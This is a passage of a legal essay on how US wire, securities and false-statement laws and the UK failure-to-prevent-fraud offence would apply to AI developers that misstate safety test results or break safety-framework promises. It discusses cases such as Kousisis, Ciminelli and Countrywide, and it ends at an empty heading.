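Some lies influence a decision without changing what the listener gets for his money. The federal appeals court in Atlanta considered such lies in a case about nightclubs in Miami's South Beach. The clubs' owners had hired women to pose as tourists, meet visiting businessmen and bring them in for drinks. Prosecutors said that staff poured vodka into the men's beer, hid the prices and forged signatures on credit card receipts. The owners admitted knowing about the women but denied knowing about the rest. They asked the trial judge to tell the jury that hiding the fact that the women worked for the clubs was not enough, by itself, for a conviction. The judge refused, and the jury convicted them on several counts.

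Judge Amul Thapar (2016), in *United States v. Takhalov*, ruled for the appeals court that the jury should have had that instruction. He imagined a man who phones his neighbour and falsely tells her that his child is very ill. When she rushes over, he asks her to change a dollar into quarters. If the dollar is real, he has not defrauded her, because she received exactly what he offered. If it is counterfeit, he has. In Thapar's view, the lie must concern the bargain itself, usually the price or the characteristics of the goods. A barman who pours cheap bourbon and calls it a rare one therefore commits fraud, but a salesman who pretends to be the buyer's long-lost cousin does not.

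A safety statement will often pass this test because it describes the product. Thapar distinguished an earlier case in which sales agents had lied about the risks of an investment, and he counted those lies as about the bargain. A false claim that outside experts had tested a model would probably count too. It is less clear whether he would have counted a developer's false claim to customers that it had never worked for the military. The model would be the same either way, although some customers might have chosen the developer because of that claim alone.

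Frohock and Jiménez recount in a law review article that a concurring opinion from the same court called the decision's reasoning puzzling three years later. They defend a narrower reading, in which the harm a defendant had in mind matters because it is part of the intent to defraud.

### What counts as property

The wire fraud statute covers schemes "to defraud, or for obtaining money or property" by deception. The "or" seems to create two crimes, and for decades lower courts let prosecutors charge people with depriving others of intangible things such as privacy or an honest election. The Supreme Court stopped this in *McNally v. United States* (1987), holding that the fraud statutes protect only property. Congress then restored one of the lost rights, the right to "honest services", but the Court later limited it to bribery and kickbacks, so it would not normally cover a developer that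 lies about its tests.

In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), Carl Cleveland and others had made false statements to the Louisiana State Police when applying for permission to run video poker machines. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that such a licence is not property under the fraud statutes. It may be worth a great deal to its holder, but the state, the supposed victim, has only a power to regulate. If a government licensed AI models, a developer could lie to get a permit worth billions of dollars without committing property fraud against the government.

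*Kelly v. United States* (2020) concerned allies of New Jersey's governor who cut the number of toll lanes serving the town of Fort Lee at the George Washington Bridge. They did it to punish the town's mayor for not supporting the governor's re-election, and said they were conducting a traffic study. According to SCOTUSblog's *Kelly v. United States*, the justices held unanimously that this was not wire fraud, because the officials were not aiming to obtain money or property. The scheme cost the bridge authority some staff wages, but these were incidental, and the property must be something the liar is trying to obtain.

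Prosecutors also used to get around the property requirement with the "right to control" theory, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). Under that theory, it was enough to deprive a victim of "potentially valuable economic information" that it needed in deciding how to use its assets. Louis Ciminelli ran a construction company in New York State and paid a well-connected lobbyist at least $100,000 a year. He helped to write the selection criteria for a state-funded building programme so that they described his own company, which then won a $750 million project in Buffalo. At trial, prosecutors relied on the right to control theory rather than arguing that he had cheated the programme out of the contract money. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 28 months in prison.

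The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The law had not traditionally treated a right to information useful for making a decision as property, and doing so now could make almost any deceptive act a federal crime. Even the government had stopped defending the theory by then. In a footnote, the Court also rejected the argument that owning a share includes a right to accurate information.

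A developer that hides a frightening test result deprives many people of information they would want. Before *Ciminelli*, a prosecutor in New York might have built a wire fraud case on that alone. Now the prosecutor must identify the money or other property the developer was trying to get.

### Fraud without financial loss

Prosecutors could still charge people with lying to get a contract. But a victim who pays the market price and receives good work has arguably lost nothing, and the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether this was a defence. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025).

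Stamatios Kousisis was a project manager at Alpha Painting, which Pennsylvania's transport department hired to work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Federal money paid for much of the work, on condition that "disadvantaged" businesses, which are mostly owned by women or racial minorities, got a share. Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one such business, Markias. But Markias only passed invoices and cheques between Alpha and the real suppliers, for which it received about $170,000. The repairs were satisfactory, and Alpha made a gross profit of more than $20 million. A jury convicted Kousisis and the company of wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to nearly six years in prison.

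The justices upheld the convictions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, pointed out that the statute refers to obtaining money or property and does not mention loss. A collector who pays a fair price for a sculpture has still obtained it. The common law did not always require a loss either. In 1840 Maine's highest court upheld the conviction of a man who had traded away a horse by claiming it was a particular horse called "the Charley", although he insisted that the one he supplied was just as good. This is called fraudulent inducement, which means getting someone to enter a deal by lying, even if they receive value and lose no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the victim's injury as having spent money in reliance on lies.

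Barrett said that this did not revive the theory the Court had rejected in *Ciminelli*, because Kousisis sought money and not control over information. The distinction is real but fairly thin, because prosecutors can often describe the same scheme either way, and they now know to describe it in the indictment as a scheme to obtain money.

All nine justices agreed that the convictions should stand, but three wrote separately, mostly about how far the ruling should go. Justice Neil Gorsuch described a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction out of embarrassment but does the job very well. On his reading of a footnote in Barrett's opinion, she could face up to 20 years in prison. He would require proof that the victim did not get what the defendant promised. Kousisis's conviction meets that requirement, since the department paid for work that used disadvantaged firms and did not get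 it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also wanted to decide only cases where the buyer receives something materially different from what the seller promised. She left open whether a car salesman commits fraud if he tells the truth about the car but invents a rival buyer.

Barrett answered such worries by saying that a trivial lie is not material. But she did not decide what "material" means in these cases, because Kousisis had never disputed the point. His lawyers proposed the ordinary test, under which a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it. The government, oddly, proposed a test that is harder for prosecutors to meet, requiring that the lie go to the essence of the bargain. A commentator on SCOTUSblog thought the government was unlikely to retreat from that position in later cases.

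Justice Clarence Thomas would hold the government to the materiality standard, and he doubted that Kousisis's lies would have met it. The contracts were for repairing bridges, but they ran to more than a thousand pages and contained many requirements with little connection to that purpose. He cited an example from an earlier case, in which the government buys health services and requires the contractor to use American-made staplers. A contractor that uses foreign staplers has not necessarily defrauded anyone. Thomas added that if an agency knows about violations and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that it does not consider the requirement material. Sotomayor disagreed with him about Kousisis's lies, because the department had expressly called the requirement material and could have lost its federal funding by ignoring it.

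Lower courts have begun to combine the two lines of cases. In *United States v. Russ* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, which had decided *Takhalov*, considered a scheme to sell fake nursing diplomas and transcripts to people who then got jobs in health care. The court said that *Kousisis* had partly overruled *Takhalov*, but it still asked whether the lie was about the nature of the bargain. It decided that the lie was, because the employers had paid for qualified nurses and received counterfeit ones, and it would not have mattered if the nurses had done adequate work. The opinion is unpublished, but a prosecutor in an AI case could use its reasoning to compare a model with invented test results to a nurse with an invented diploma. Under that reasoning, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had worked well.

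### One lie and five audiences

Suppose a developer writes, "Independent experts spent a month trying to get help from this model with a biological weapon, and none succeeded." In fact two succeeded, and the executives who approved the sentence knew this because they had read the experts' report. Whether the executives have committed a crime, and which one, depends largely on whom they told and why.

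| Audience | Offence most likely to apply | Hardest element to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor | Securities fraud or wire fraud | A connection with a purchase or sale, if the developer was not selling shares at the time |
| Paying customer | Wire fraud | Materiality, if the customer's work has nothing to do with biology |
| Government buyer | Wire fraud; also section 1001 if the buyer is federal | Materiality, if the contract does not mention testing |
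| Regulator | Section 1001; also section 371 if two or more people planned the lie | A federal matter that the lie could influence |
| General public | Often none | That the developer was after money or property |

The case is strongest if the developer puts the sentence in a presentation to investors while raising money. The developer wants their money, so the property requirement is easy to meet and prosecutors can charge wire fraud. Securities fraud also requires a connection with buying or selling a security. The Fifth Circuit (2025) quotes that requirement from 18 U.S.C. 1348 and notes that the statute borrows key concepts from mail and wire fraud. Section 1348 covers only companies that have registered their securities with the SEC or must file reports with it. For a private developer, prosecutors would use the older 15 U.S.C. 78ff with Rule 10b-5, which also covers private share sales.

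If the same sentence appears in a blog post while nobody is buying the developer's shares, it is hard to connect it to a purchase or sale. Once the shares trade on an exchange, people buy and sell them every day, and courts readily find a connection when a company makes a public statement that investors could be expected to rely on. Listing its shares therefore exposes a developer to criminal liability for safety statements that carried little risk before. Someone who already owns shares and keeps them is not a victim of securities fraud, because he neither bought nor sold. The footnote in *Ciminelli* also prevents prosecutors from treating his wish for accurate information as property.

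The defence in an investor case would probably say that the lie was not material. It could argue that one more bad result would not have put investors off, since they have put large sums into companies that openly warn of catastrophe. The prosecutor would reply that a general warning is very different from a failed test of a specific product, which could delay the launch or bring lawsuits.

When the victim is a paying customer, the property is the fee. The prosecution has a strong case if the customer is a drug company that wants to use the model in its laboratories and asked for the test results before signing. The case is weaker if the customer is an accounting firm that uses the model for tax returns and is happy with it. The ordinary test of materiality might still be met, since a reasonable firm might not want to deal with a company whose product can help make a weapon. But the prosecutor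 would probably lose under the essence-of-the-bargain test. Gorsuch would ask whether the month of expert testing was part of what the developer had promised the firm, or only made the developer look like a respectable supplier.

A government buyer is in much the same position as Pennsylvania's transport department, and prosecutors would not have to show that it overpaid. An agency can settle most of the argument about materiality in advance by making the outside testing a condition of the contract and enforcing it. If the requirement is one of hundreds in an annex, the developer's lawyers will compare it to the stapler requirement. They would have an even better argument if officials had heard about the two successful experts and renewed the contract anyway.

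If the developer tells the same lie to a regulator to avoid restrictions on its model, the wire fraud statute generally does not apply, because a regulatory decision is not property under *Cleveland* and *Kelly*. Prosecutors have one possible answer in *United States v. Blumeyer* (1997), an insurance case in which a federal appeals court upheld fraud convictions of defendants who had misled state regulators to protect a scheme that was taking money from customers. Other appeals courts have held that the person deceived must also be the person who loses the property, so this argument would not work everywhere. It also requires that the developer was cheating customers, so it does not help when the danger is to people who never bought anything.

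Fraud is hardest to prove when a developer makes a safety statement to the general public, because members of the public usually give the developer nothing in return. An advertisement is different because it seeks their money. Federal prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud in 2014 over its reassurances about the safety of cars it was selling to the public. A business school dean at Temple University went to prison for helping to send false data to a magazine that ranked business schools, after prosecutors persuaded a jury that he was seeking tuition from students who read the rankings. A developer that posts the statement beside a price list is in a similar position.

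Money does not have to be the developer's only aim. Most developers are businesses, so prosecutors will often be able to argue that a false reassurance was meant to help sales, but they would need evidence of that. An email saying "we'll lose the bank contract if this gets out" suggests that the developer was after money. If the email instead says "the legislature will pass that bill if this gets out," it suggests that the developer was trying to influence a regulatory decision, and the sales that follow from avoiding the law may look incidental, like the wages in *Kelly*. Avoided compliance costs do not help the prosecution much either, because that money already belonged to the developer.

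The property requirement leaves a serious gap. A developer could keep its most dangerous model for its own use and lie about it to prevent a public outcry. Nobody buys the model, so there is no customer to defraud, and if the company is private and not raising money, there may be no investor either. Millions of people would lose the chance to demand precautions. That seems worse than the loss to a transport department whose painter used the wrong supplier, but under *Ciminelli* the public's interest in knowing the truth is not property.

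### Lying to the federal government

The three federal offences that protect the government's own work fill part of this gap, because they apply even when the liar was not after money. In *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court noted that fraudulent inducement does not make every lie covered by sections 1001 and 371 wire fraud.

Section 1001 makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully about something material in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. It covers unsworn statements, in voluntary meetings as well as compulsory reports, even if the official doesn't believe them. A lie is material if it had a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision, or was capable of influencing it. This standard is easy to meet, and most courts would consider it met if the two successful tests could have led officials to ask for more testing. If the agency has no power over the model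 and no decision to make, the prosecutor will find even this hard to prove.

Section 1001 covers much less of what developers tell politicians. In Congress, it applies only to administrative matters, such as payments and required filings, and to investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or other congressional body. It probably doesn't cover an executive who repeats the false sentence to a senator over lunch, hoping to defeat a bill. The same is probably true of an executive who says it only to the public or to a foreign government body, such as the British institute that tests AI models. A prosecutor might argue that a developer lied in a federal matter when it published a system card that it knew federal officials were using in a review, but that argument would be new for this kind of document.

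Section 371 covers an agreement between two or more people to defraud the United States, if at least one of them acts to carry it out. Since the 1920s the Supreme Court has read "defraud" here to include obstructing a lawful government function by deceit, so the plan does not need to be about money. Two employees of the same company can make such an agreement. The Justice Department charged Boeing under this section over what its pilots had told the aviation regulator. Prosecutors must prove an agreement to deceive, and people in a large organisation can produce a false report without one. If one engineer leaves out the two successful tests and nobody else knows, there is no conspiracy. The target must also be a federal function, so a plan to mislead a private company that receives federal funds is not enough.

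Section 1519 applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, hides or falsifies a document or other record, intending to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper handling of any other matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The investigation need not have started, as long as the person had one in mind. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a fisherman who had disposed of undersized fish, because the law covers only objects that record or preserve information. A log of an AI model's test results is plainly such an object.

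The offence under section 1519 depends on why the person changed the record. If an engineer deletes the two successful attempts from the log because the FTC has asked for the log, or because he expects it to, he has probably committed the offence. If he deletes them to make the system card look better, with no federal matter in mind, section 1519 does not apply.

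## What the speaker must have known and intended

Suppose a developer tries to raise money by telling investors, "Our model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons." The real figure is 70 per cent, and the false claim could influence investors. Whether anyone has committed a crime then depends on what the people behind the claim knew and intended. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind in a fraud case scienter, and courts recognise several degrees of it.

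| State of mind | The chief executive who made the claim | What it is enough for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Did not know the figure was wrong, but should have | Some civil claims, but not fraud |
| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk that it was wrong and used it anyway | Civil securities fraud; in many courts it also helps to prove wire fraud |
| Deliberate ignorance | Thought it was probably wrong and took steps to avoid finding out | Counts as knowledge |
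| Knowledge | Knew it was wrong | Proves that she lied, but not what she wanted |
| Intent to defraud | Meant to deceive investors and get their money | Wire fraud; securities fraud under 18 U.S.C. 1348 |
| Wilfulness | Also realised that she was doing wrong | Securities fraud under 15 U.S.C. 78ff; section 1001 has a stricter version |

The Supreme Court held in 1976 that investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must prove more than carelessness. It has never ruled on whether recklessness is enough, but every federal appeals court that has considered the question has held that it is. When investors sue over a forecast by a company whose stock is already publicly traded, Congress generally requires them to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading. Part of the Securities Act lets the SEC sue over false statements in the sale of securities by proving only negligence.

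The two criminal securities laws require slightly different states of mind. Section 1348 punishes anyone who knowingly carries out a scheme to defraud. The older law, 78ff, punishes wilful violations, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant realised the act was wrongful, even if she had never heard of Rule 10b-5. However, a defendant who proves that she did not know of the rule cannot go to prison under 78ff for breaking it. The Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that a person who lies to the government violates section 1001 only if she knew that lying was unlawful.

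### Deceiving and cheating

A wire fraud scheme does not have to succeed to be a crime, which makes proof of intent critical. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Intent to Defraud*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, quotes a court making this point.

Courts used to disagree about whether an intent to deceive was enough. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a trial judge was wrong to instruct the jury that wire fraud requires an intent to "deceive or cheat". The judge should have said "deceive and cheat", because the defendant must intend to use the deception to take money or property. The court upheld the conviction because the mistake had not affected the verdict. Three years later the Fifth Circuit decided that its own model instruction on intent was wrong, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Ruling May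 Beget Fraud Jury Instruction Appeals* (2023). It also upheld the convictions of the four defendants, who had run a group of property funds.

A chief executive who inflates the refusal rate to impress other researchers at a conference intends to deceive but not to cheat. If she gives investors the same figure to get them to buy shares, she intends both. She need not plan to keep any of the money herself. Under the Third Circuit's *Fraud Offenses*, model jury instructions for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, jurors may consider whether the defendant wanted to benefit "someone else", which could be her employer.

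Some older rulings also required intent to harm the victim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proof of Fraudulent Intent* quotes a 1994 ruling in which the court wrote that deceit alone was not enough without a "contemplated harm to the victim". Since *Kousisis*, prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant intended the victim to lose money overall. Getting the victim to pay because of a lie is probably harm enough.

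### Not caring whether it is true

A speaker may not know whether her claim is true. Suppose a chief executive asks for the refusal rate an hour before meeting investors. Her staff tell her the tests are unfinished, and she decides to say 99 per cent because it sounds right. She does not know the figure is false, but she is pretending to have a basis for it.

Appeals courts have treated this sort of recklessness as close to lying for decades. In *United States v. Boyer* (1982), Carl Benson appealed his mail and securities fraud convictions because the trial judge had told the jury that reckless indifference to the truth was equivalent to intentional misrepresentation. The Third Circuit upheld the convictions. In *United States v. Alfred J. Cusino*, a wire fraud case the Ninth Circuit decided the same year, a man who had sought investors for an "energy multiplier" argued that prosecutors had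 not proved he meant to defraud anyone. The court answered that reckless indifference to the truth shows fraudulent intent, and that his extravagant claims for the device clearly showed such intent.

Courts use recklessness in two ways, and the difference can matter to a defendant. In the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, the pattern jury instruction defines false statements to include those the speaker knew were untrue and those made "with reckless indifference to their truth", but the jury must still find that she intended to deceive or cheat. The Third Circuit's commentary instead treats a reckless misstatement as evidence from which a jury may infer that intent. Under either approach, the jury can acquit a reckless speaker if it doubts that she was trying to get anyone's money.

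Charles McCall, the former chairman of the health care company McKesson HBOC, asked the Supreme Court to rule that recklessness cannot support a conviction for securities fraud. Alternatively, he argued that the jury should have received the definition of recklessness used in civil cases. SCOTUSblog's *McCall v. United States* quotes that definition from his petition. It requires an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger of misleading people that is either known to the speaker or so obvious that she must have been aware of it. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2012.

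None of this covers ordinary error. If an analyst puts the wrong column into a spreadsheet and the chief executive reads out the result, the executive may have been negligent in not having it checked. But she had no reason to doubt the figure, so a jury could not reasonably find her reckless.

### Choosing not to know

An executive who suspects that a claim is false may prefer not to find out. In the leading case on deliberate ignorance, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the French company SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer with an outer casing that stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that wanted to supply the American market, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied all but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that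 it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was leading its customers to infringe a patent. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight justices, held that deliberate ignorance can take the place of knowledge if the defendant personally believes it highly probable that the fact is true and takes "deliberate actions" to avoid finding out. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Alito thought this test too weak because it required neither a belief in a high probability nor any action to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost. Its president held many American patents, and Alito could see no reason for him to have withheld information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

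This was a civil case, but Alito took the test from criminal appeals, and criminal courts now rely on his version. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, partly because the Court, without having heard from criminal defence lawyers, seemed to be approving the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since a jury that sees someone avoiding the evidence can often infer that he knew the truth. He added that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false.

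Developers often employ a red team to find a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. Suppose the head of the red team writes to the chief executive, "The biology results are bad. You should read our report before you talk to investors." She replies, "Don't send it to me until the money is in," and then tells investors that the model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests. She meets both requirements, because the message gave her good reason to think the claim was false and she took a step to avoid learning more. If she had instead received the report as one of dozens that month and never opened it, she would meet neither requirement.

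A harder case is an executive who is suspicious but does not ask. Alito required deliberate actions, which suggests that doing nothing is not enough. But a footnote to his opinion lists the versions of the test that different appeals courts had used, and one covers a person who knew of facts suggesting a crime "and yet she intentionally failed to investigate those facts". A prosecutor could cite this version against an executive who had always read the red team's reports but skipped one she had heard was bad.

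If a chief executive stops a biology test halfway because the early results are alarming, she has already seen them and is not ignorant of anything important. If she cancels the test before it starts, there are no results for her to avoid. She may still suspect that the model is dangerous, but suspicion about an untested model will seldom amount to believing there is a high probability that it is. Prosecutors would do better to look at what the company said afterward. If its system card reports that "our evaluations found no evidence" of dangerous abilities, and she knows that she cancelled the evaluation most likely to find some, she knows the fact that makes the statement a half-truth.

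Deliberate ignorance only replaces knowledge. The jury must still find that she was trying to get money or property.

### Honest belief

Someone who believes what she says does not intend to deceive, so good faith is a complete defense to fraud. Defendants often want the judge to give the jury a separate instruction on good faith. The Third Circuit usually considers this unnecessary, because a jury that finds intent to defraud has already rejected good faith. The wire fraud statute therefore does not need a written good-faith exception like the one in California's SB 53.

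The speaker's belief must be about the statement itself. The Ninth Circuit's *Intent to Defraud* includes an instruction that jurors may consider whether the defendant honestly believed "the specific misrepresentations alleged in the indictment" were true. Under the same instruction, expecting the victims to get their money back or lose nothing is no defence. The Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions* on wire fraud also reject intent to repay as a defence. The Third Circuit has not settled the point, and once suggested that actual repayment, along with other evidence, might help a defendant accused of passing cheques between accounts to create false balances.

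This is a serious problem for founders who are sure that their product will eventually work. Suppose a company sells a monitor meant to stop AI agents from doing damage. It catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions, but the founder tells a customer that it catches 95 per cent. She sincerely expects it to reach 95 per cent before the customer installs it, and she may be right. But her claim is about the monitor as it is now, and she knows the claim is false. Juries have convicted founders who said they believed in their technology, including Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos and Trevor Milton of the truck maker Nikola.

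If the founder had said "we expect it to catch 95 per cent by the spring", her optimism would be a good defence. The jury would have to decide whether she really expected it, and would naturally consider what her engineers had told her. A forecast can be honest without being sensible, but the less sensible it is, the harder it is to persuade a jury that she believed it.

A chief executive who asks her biosecurity team for the refusal rate and repeats their answer has good evidence of good faith, provided she told the team what the figure was for and had no reason to distrust their answer. She loses most of that protection if she asked several teams and used the only answer she liked.

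Reliance on a lawyer works in a similar way. Courts generally require that the defendant sought the advice before acting, told the lawyer all the important facts and then followed the advice honestly. Pentalpha's letter gave it almost no protection because its lawyer did not know about the copying, and a letter approving a system card would be just as weak if the lawyer had never heard of the failed tests. Engineers have to supply the test results before a lawyer can advise whether a sentence is misleading in light of them. A defendant who relies on legal advice must also normally let prosecutors see her communications with the lawyer on that subject, which may hurt her more than the defence helps.

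### Broken promises

A safety framework consists largely of promises, and a broken promise is fraud only if the speaker did not mean to keep it when she made it. The Second Circuit's decision in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016) shows how far this rule goes. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the housing market. It promised in its contracts that the loans would be of investment quality on delivery. In 2007 it introduced a faster way of approving loans, and many of the loans were bad.

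Edward O'Donnell, a former employee, sued in 2012, and the government took up the case. It relied on a law that lets it seek civil penalties for mail or wire fraud affecting a bank, so it had to prove that Countrywide had committed such fraud. The government showed that three executives had learned about the poor loans from colleagues and internal quality reports, and that the company had kept selling them. The jury found fraud, and the judge imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on Countrywide and its co-defendants in the Bank of America group, and $1 million on Rebecca Mairone, one of the three executives.

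The appeals court reversed the whole judgment. It imagined a manufacturer that promises to deliver widgets of a certain standard for five years and means to do so, but later runs into production trouble and knowingly ships substandard widgets without saying so. The court decided that this manufacturer has broken its contract on purpose but has not committed fraud, because it meant the promise when it made it. The government had offered no evidence that Countrywide intended to break its contracts when it signed them, and it had not identified any later false statement. The court reasoned that if a deliberate breach were enough, every company that broke a contract on purpose and used the post or email to do it could face criminal charges.

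Klass, a law professor, called this a major case in *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary* (2016), partly because of its effect on the law's ability to address the wrongs behind the mortgage crisis. The court limited the ruling by distinguishing earlier cases in which companies had falsely certified compliance with a contract or falsified their bills, because those companies had told new lies to hide the breach. It also left open whether silence could be fraud if the company had a duty to speak.

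A developer's safety framework is usually a public policy rather than a contract, but the same reasoning should apply. Suppose a developer announces, "If a model reaches our highest risk level, we will stop training it until outside reviewers approve our safeguards."

If a developer sincerely promises to follow a safety rule, then drops it two years later in a published revision because a competitor has overtaken it, the developer has not committed fraud. Critics may fairly accuse it of breaking its word. Investors who relied on the promise may feel cheated, but the developer did not deceive them when they invested.

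A promise the developer never meant to keep was a lie from the start. An email from the week of publication that reads "we'd never actually stop, but the bank wants to see a policy" would be excellent evidence of this, and would also show that the developer wanted the bank's money. Without such an email, prosecutors could point out that the developer never appointed any reviewers or gave anyone the authority to stop training. Failing to stop when it had promised to would not be enough by itself under *Countrywide*.

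Between these cases is a developer that leaves the policy on its website and quietly ignores it. It is like the manufacturer that ships bad widgets, so the breach alone is not a crime. But companies usually go on to say more, and those later statements can be fraudulent. If the developer tells a customer that "we have followed our framework in every release", it makes a new claim about the past that someone there may know is false. If it keeps using the policy to win new customers after deciding not to follow it, each of them hears a promise that the developer no longer means to keep. The government made a similar argument in *Countrywide*, claiming that the company repeated its promise with every sale. The argument failed because the buyers were the same and the only promises were in the old contracts.

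A developer may also intend to keep a promise only under a condition it does not mention. For example, it might publicly promise to stop training while its executives privately agree to stop only if no competitor is close behind. Because they intend to keep the promise in some circumstances, it is hard to say that they never meant to perform it. A prosecutor would do better to call it a half-truth, since they presented a conditional plan as an unconditional one. Many policies avoid this problem by stating that the company may revise them, which protects the developer but makes the promise less useful to readers.

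### Whose mind counts

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes its employees' knowledge and intent to it. The Supreme Court approved this for criminal cases in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose staff had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The employee need not be senior, but must have committed the whole offence with the required state of mind.

This works well when one person knew the truth and told the lie, but it fails when the author of a system card honestly writes that no tester got past the safeguards, while someone in another department, who has never seen the card, knows that two did. The company has published a false statement, yet neither employee has lied. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), by Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, lawyers at a firm that defends companies, discusses an example like this.

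One answer is to add together what the employees knew. This idea, called collective knowledge, is best known from *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided in 1987 by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough went to one branch, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than that amount, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until after it received a subpoena. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and cleared the two head tellers of helping the bank break the law.

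The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court called this instruction proper and necessary because large companies divide knowledge among departments. The judge also said that the bank acted wilfully if its failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference", and the appeals court approved that too.

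Critics argue that the case established much less than it seems to. As Nyquist and her colleagues point out, the court also had evidence that one employee had a guilty mind. A teller testified that one of the head tellers knew she should report McDonough and chose not to because he was "a good customer". Other courts have since accepted that knowledge can be added up but refused to do the same with intent. A federal judge in Pennsylvania wrote in 1990 that specific intent cannot be aggregated. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a plaintiff in a civil fraud case prove a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". This seems right for fraud, which requires an intent to deceive, because combining what two honest employees knew does not show that either of them meant to deceive anyone.

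Prosecutors tested the limits again when they charged Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, after one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. They told the grand jury that the company could be guilty through the actions of all its employees, and in 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the indictment. But at trial he told the jury that it could find that the company acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. The jury convicted the company on several counts.

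The Justice Department now appears to be retreating from collective theories. In December 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, and the head of the department's Criminal Division, Matthew Galeotti, said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal outcome against a company only if they could also charge an individual. Galeotti said there might be exceptions. The next administration could change this policy, and it may take office before the time limit for bringing charges expires.

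Courts are reluctant to protect a company that divided up its knowledge on purpose, so a developer may still be liable if it keeps its test results away from the people who write its system cards. The executive who designed the division could herself be deliberately ignorant if she suspected what the testers would find and set up the departments so that she would not hear about it. Nyquist and her colleagues advise clients to avoid even the appearance of taking advantage of such divisions.

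Much more often, an executive repeats what engineers tell her. Suppose the red team reports that the model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in English but far fewer in other languages. A manager's summary gives the 99 per cent and mentions "some variation by language". A slide for the chief executive gives only the 99 per cent, and she repeats it to investors. If each person shortened the message honestly, nobody is guilty of fraud. If the manager left out the results for other languages so that investors would not hear about them, he can be guilty even though he never spoke to an investor, because federal law treats someone who wilfully causes another person to commit a forbidden act as if he had committed it himself. The company can then be guilty because of what he did. The chief executive cannot be guilty unless she saw the original report or had reason to suspect what was missing.

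Language models now draft a good deal of corporate writing, and one might put a false figure in a system card without any human noticing. A model is not a person under the fraud statutes, and it has no criminal intent that could be attributed to the company. Prosecutors would have to find a person who approved the figure knowing it was false or not caring whether it was.

### The British offence

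The United Kingdom has made large organisations criminally liable for failing to prevent fraud. Parliament created the offence in 2023, after the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, had reviewed the options. The offence came into force on 1 September 2025. According to CMS's *Failure to prevent fraud offence*, it applies to organisations that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The bigger AI developers easily meet this threshold.

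The UK government's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that an organisation may be liable for failing to prevent fraud if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other "associated person" commits a fraud intending to benefit it. Managers need not have ordered the fraud or even known about it, as Mondaq's *Are you ready for the new offence of failure to prevent fraud* notes. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. If convicted, it faces an unlimited fine.

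The new offence may not seem very radical to an American reader, because American companies are already liable for the crimes of their staff. They do not even have a defence of reasonable procedures, although prosecutors consider a good compliance programme when deciding whether to charge. The offence was a bigger change in English law, which had traditionally required prosecutors to prove guilt among the few people at the top who counted as the company's directing mind.

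The failure to prevent fraud offence also does not solve the problem of scattered knowledge. Someone must still have committed one of the listed frauds, which include false representation, failing to disclose information and false statements by company directors, according to Gowling WLG's *New failure to prevent fraud offence*. If the author of the system card and the person who knew about the failed tests were both honest, there was no fraud for the company to prevent. But English law requires slightly less knowledge on the part of the individual. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest person who makes a false representation for gain can be guilty if he knew that it might be untrue. A chief executive who invents a refusal rate for investors clearly meets that knowledge requirement.

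The offence can also apply to foreign companies if part of the fraud happens in the UK or someone there gains or loses from it. An American developer that misleads British customers would therefore need to show that it had taken reasonable steps. For safety statements, these might include requiring the testers to sign off the final text of the system card and giving them someone to take objections to.

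### Proving what someone knew

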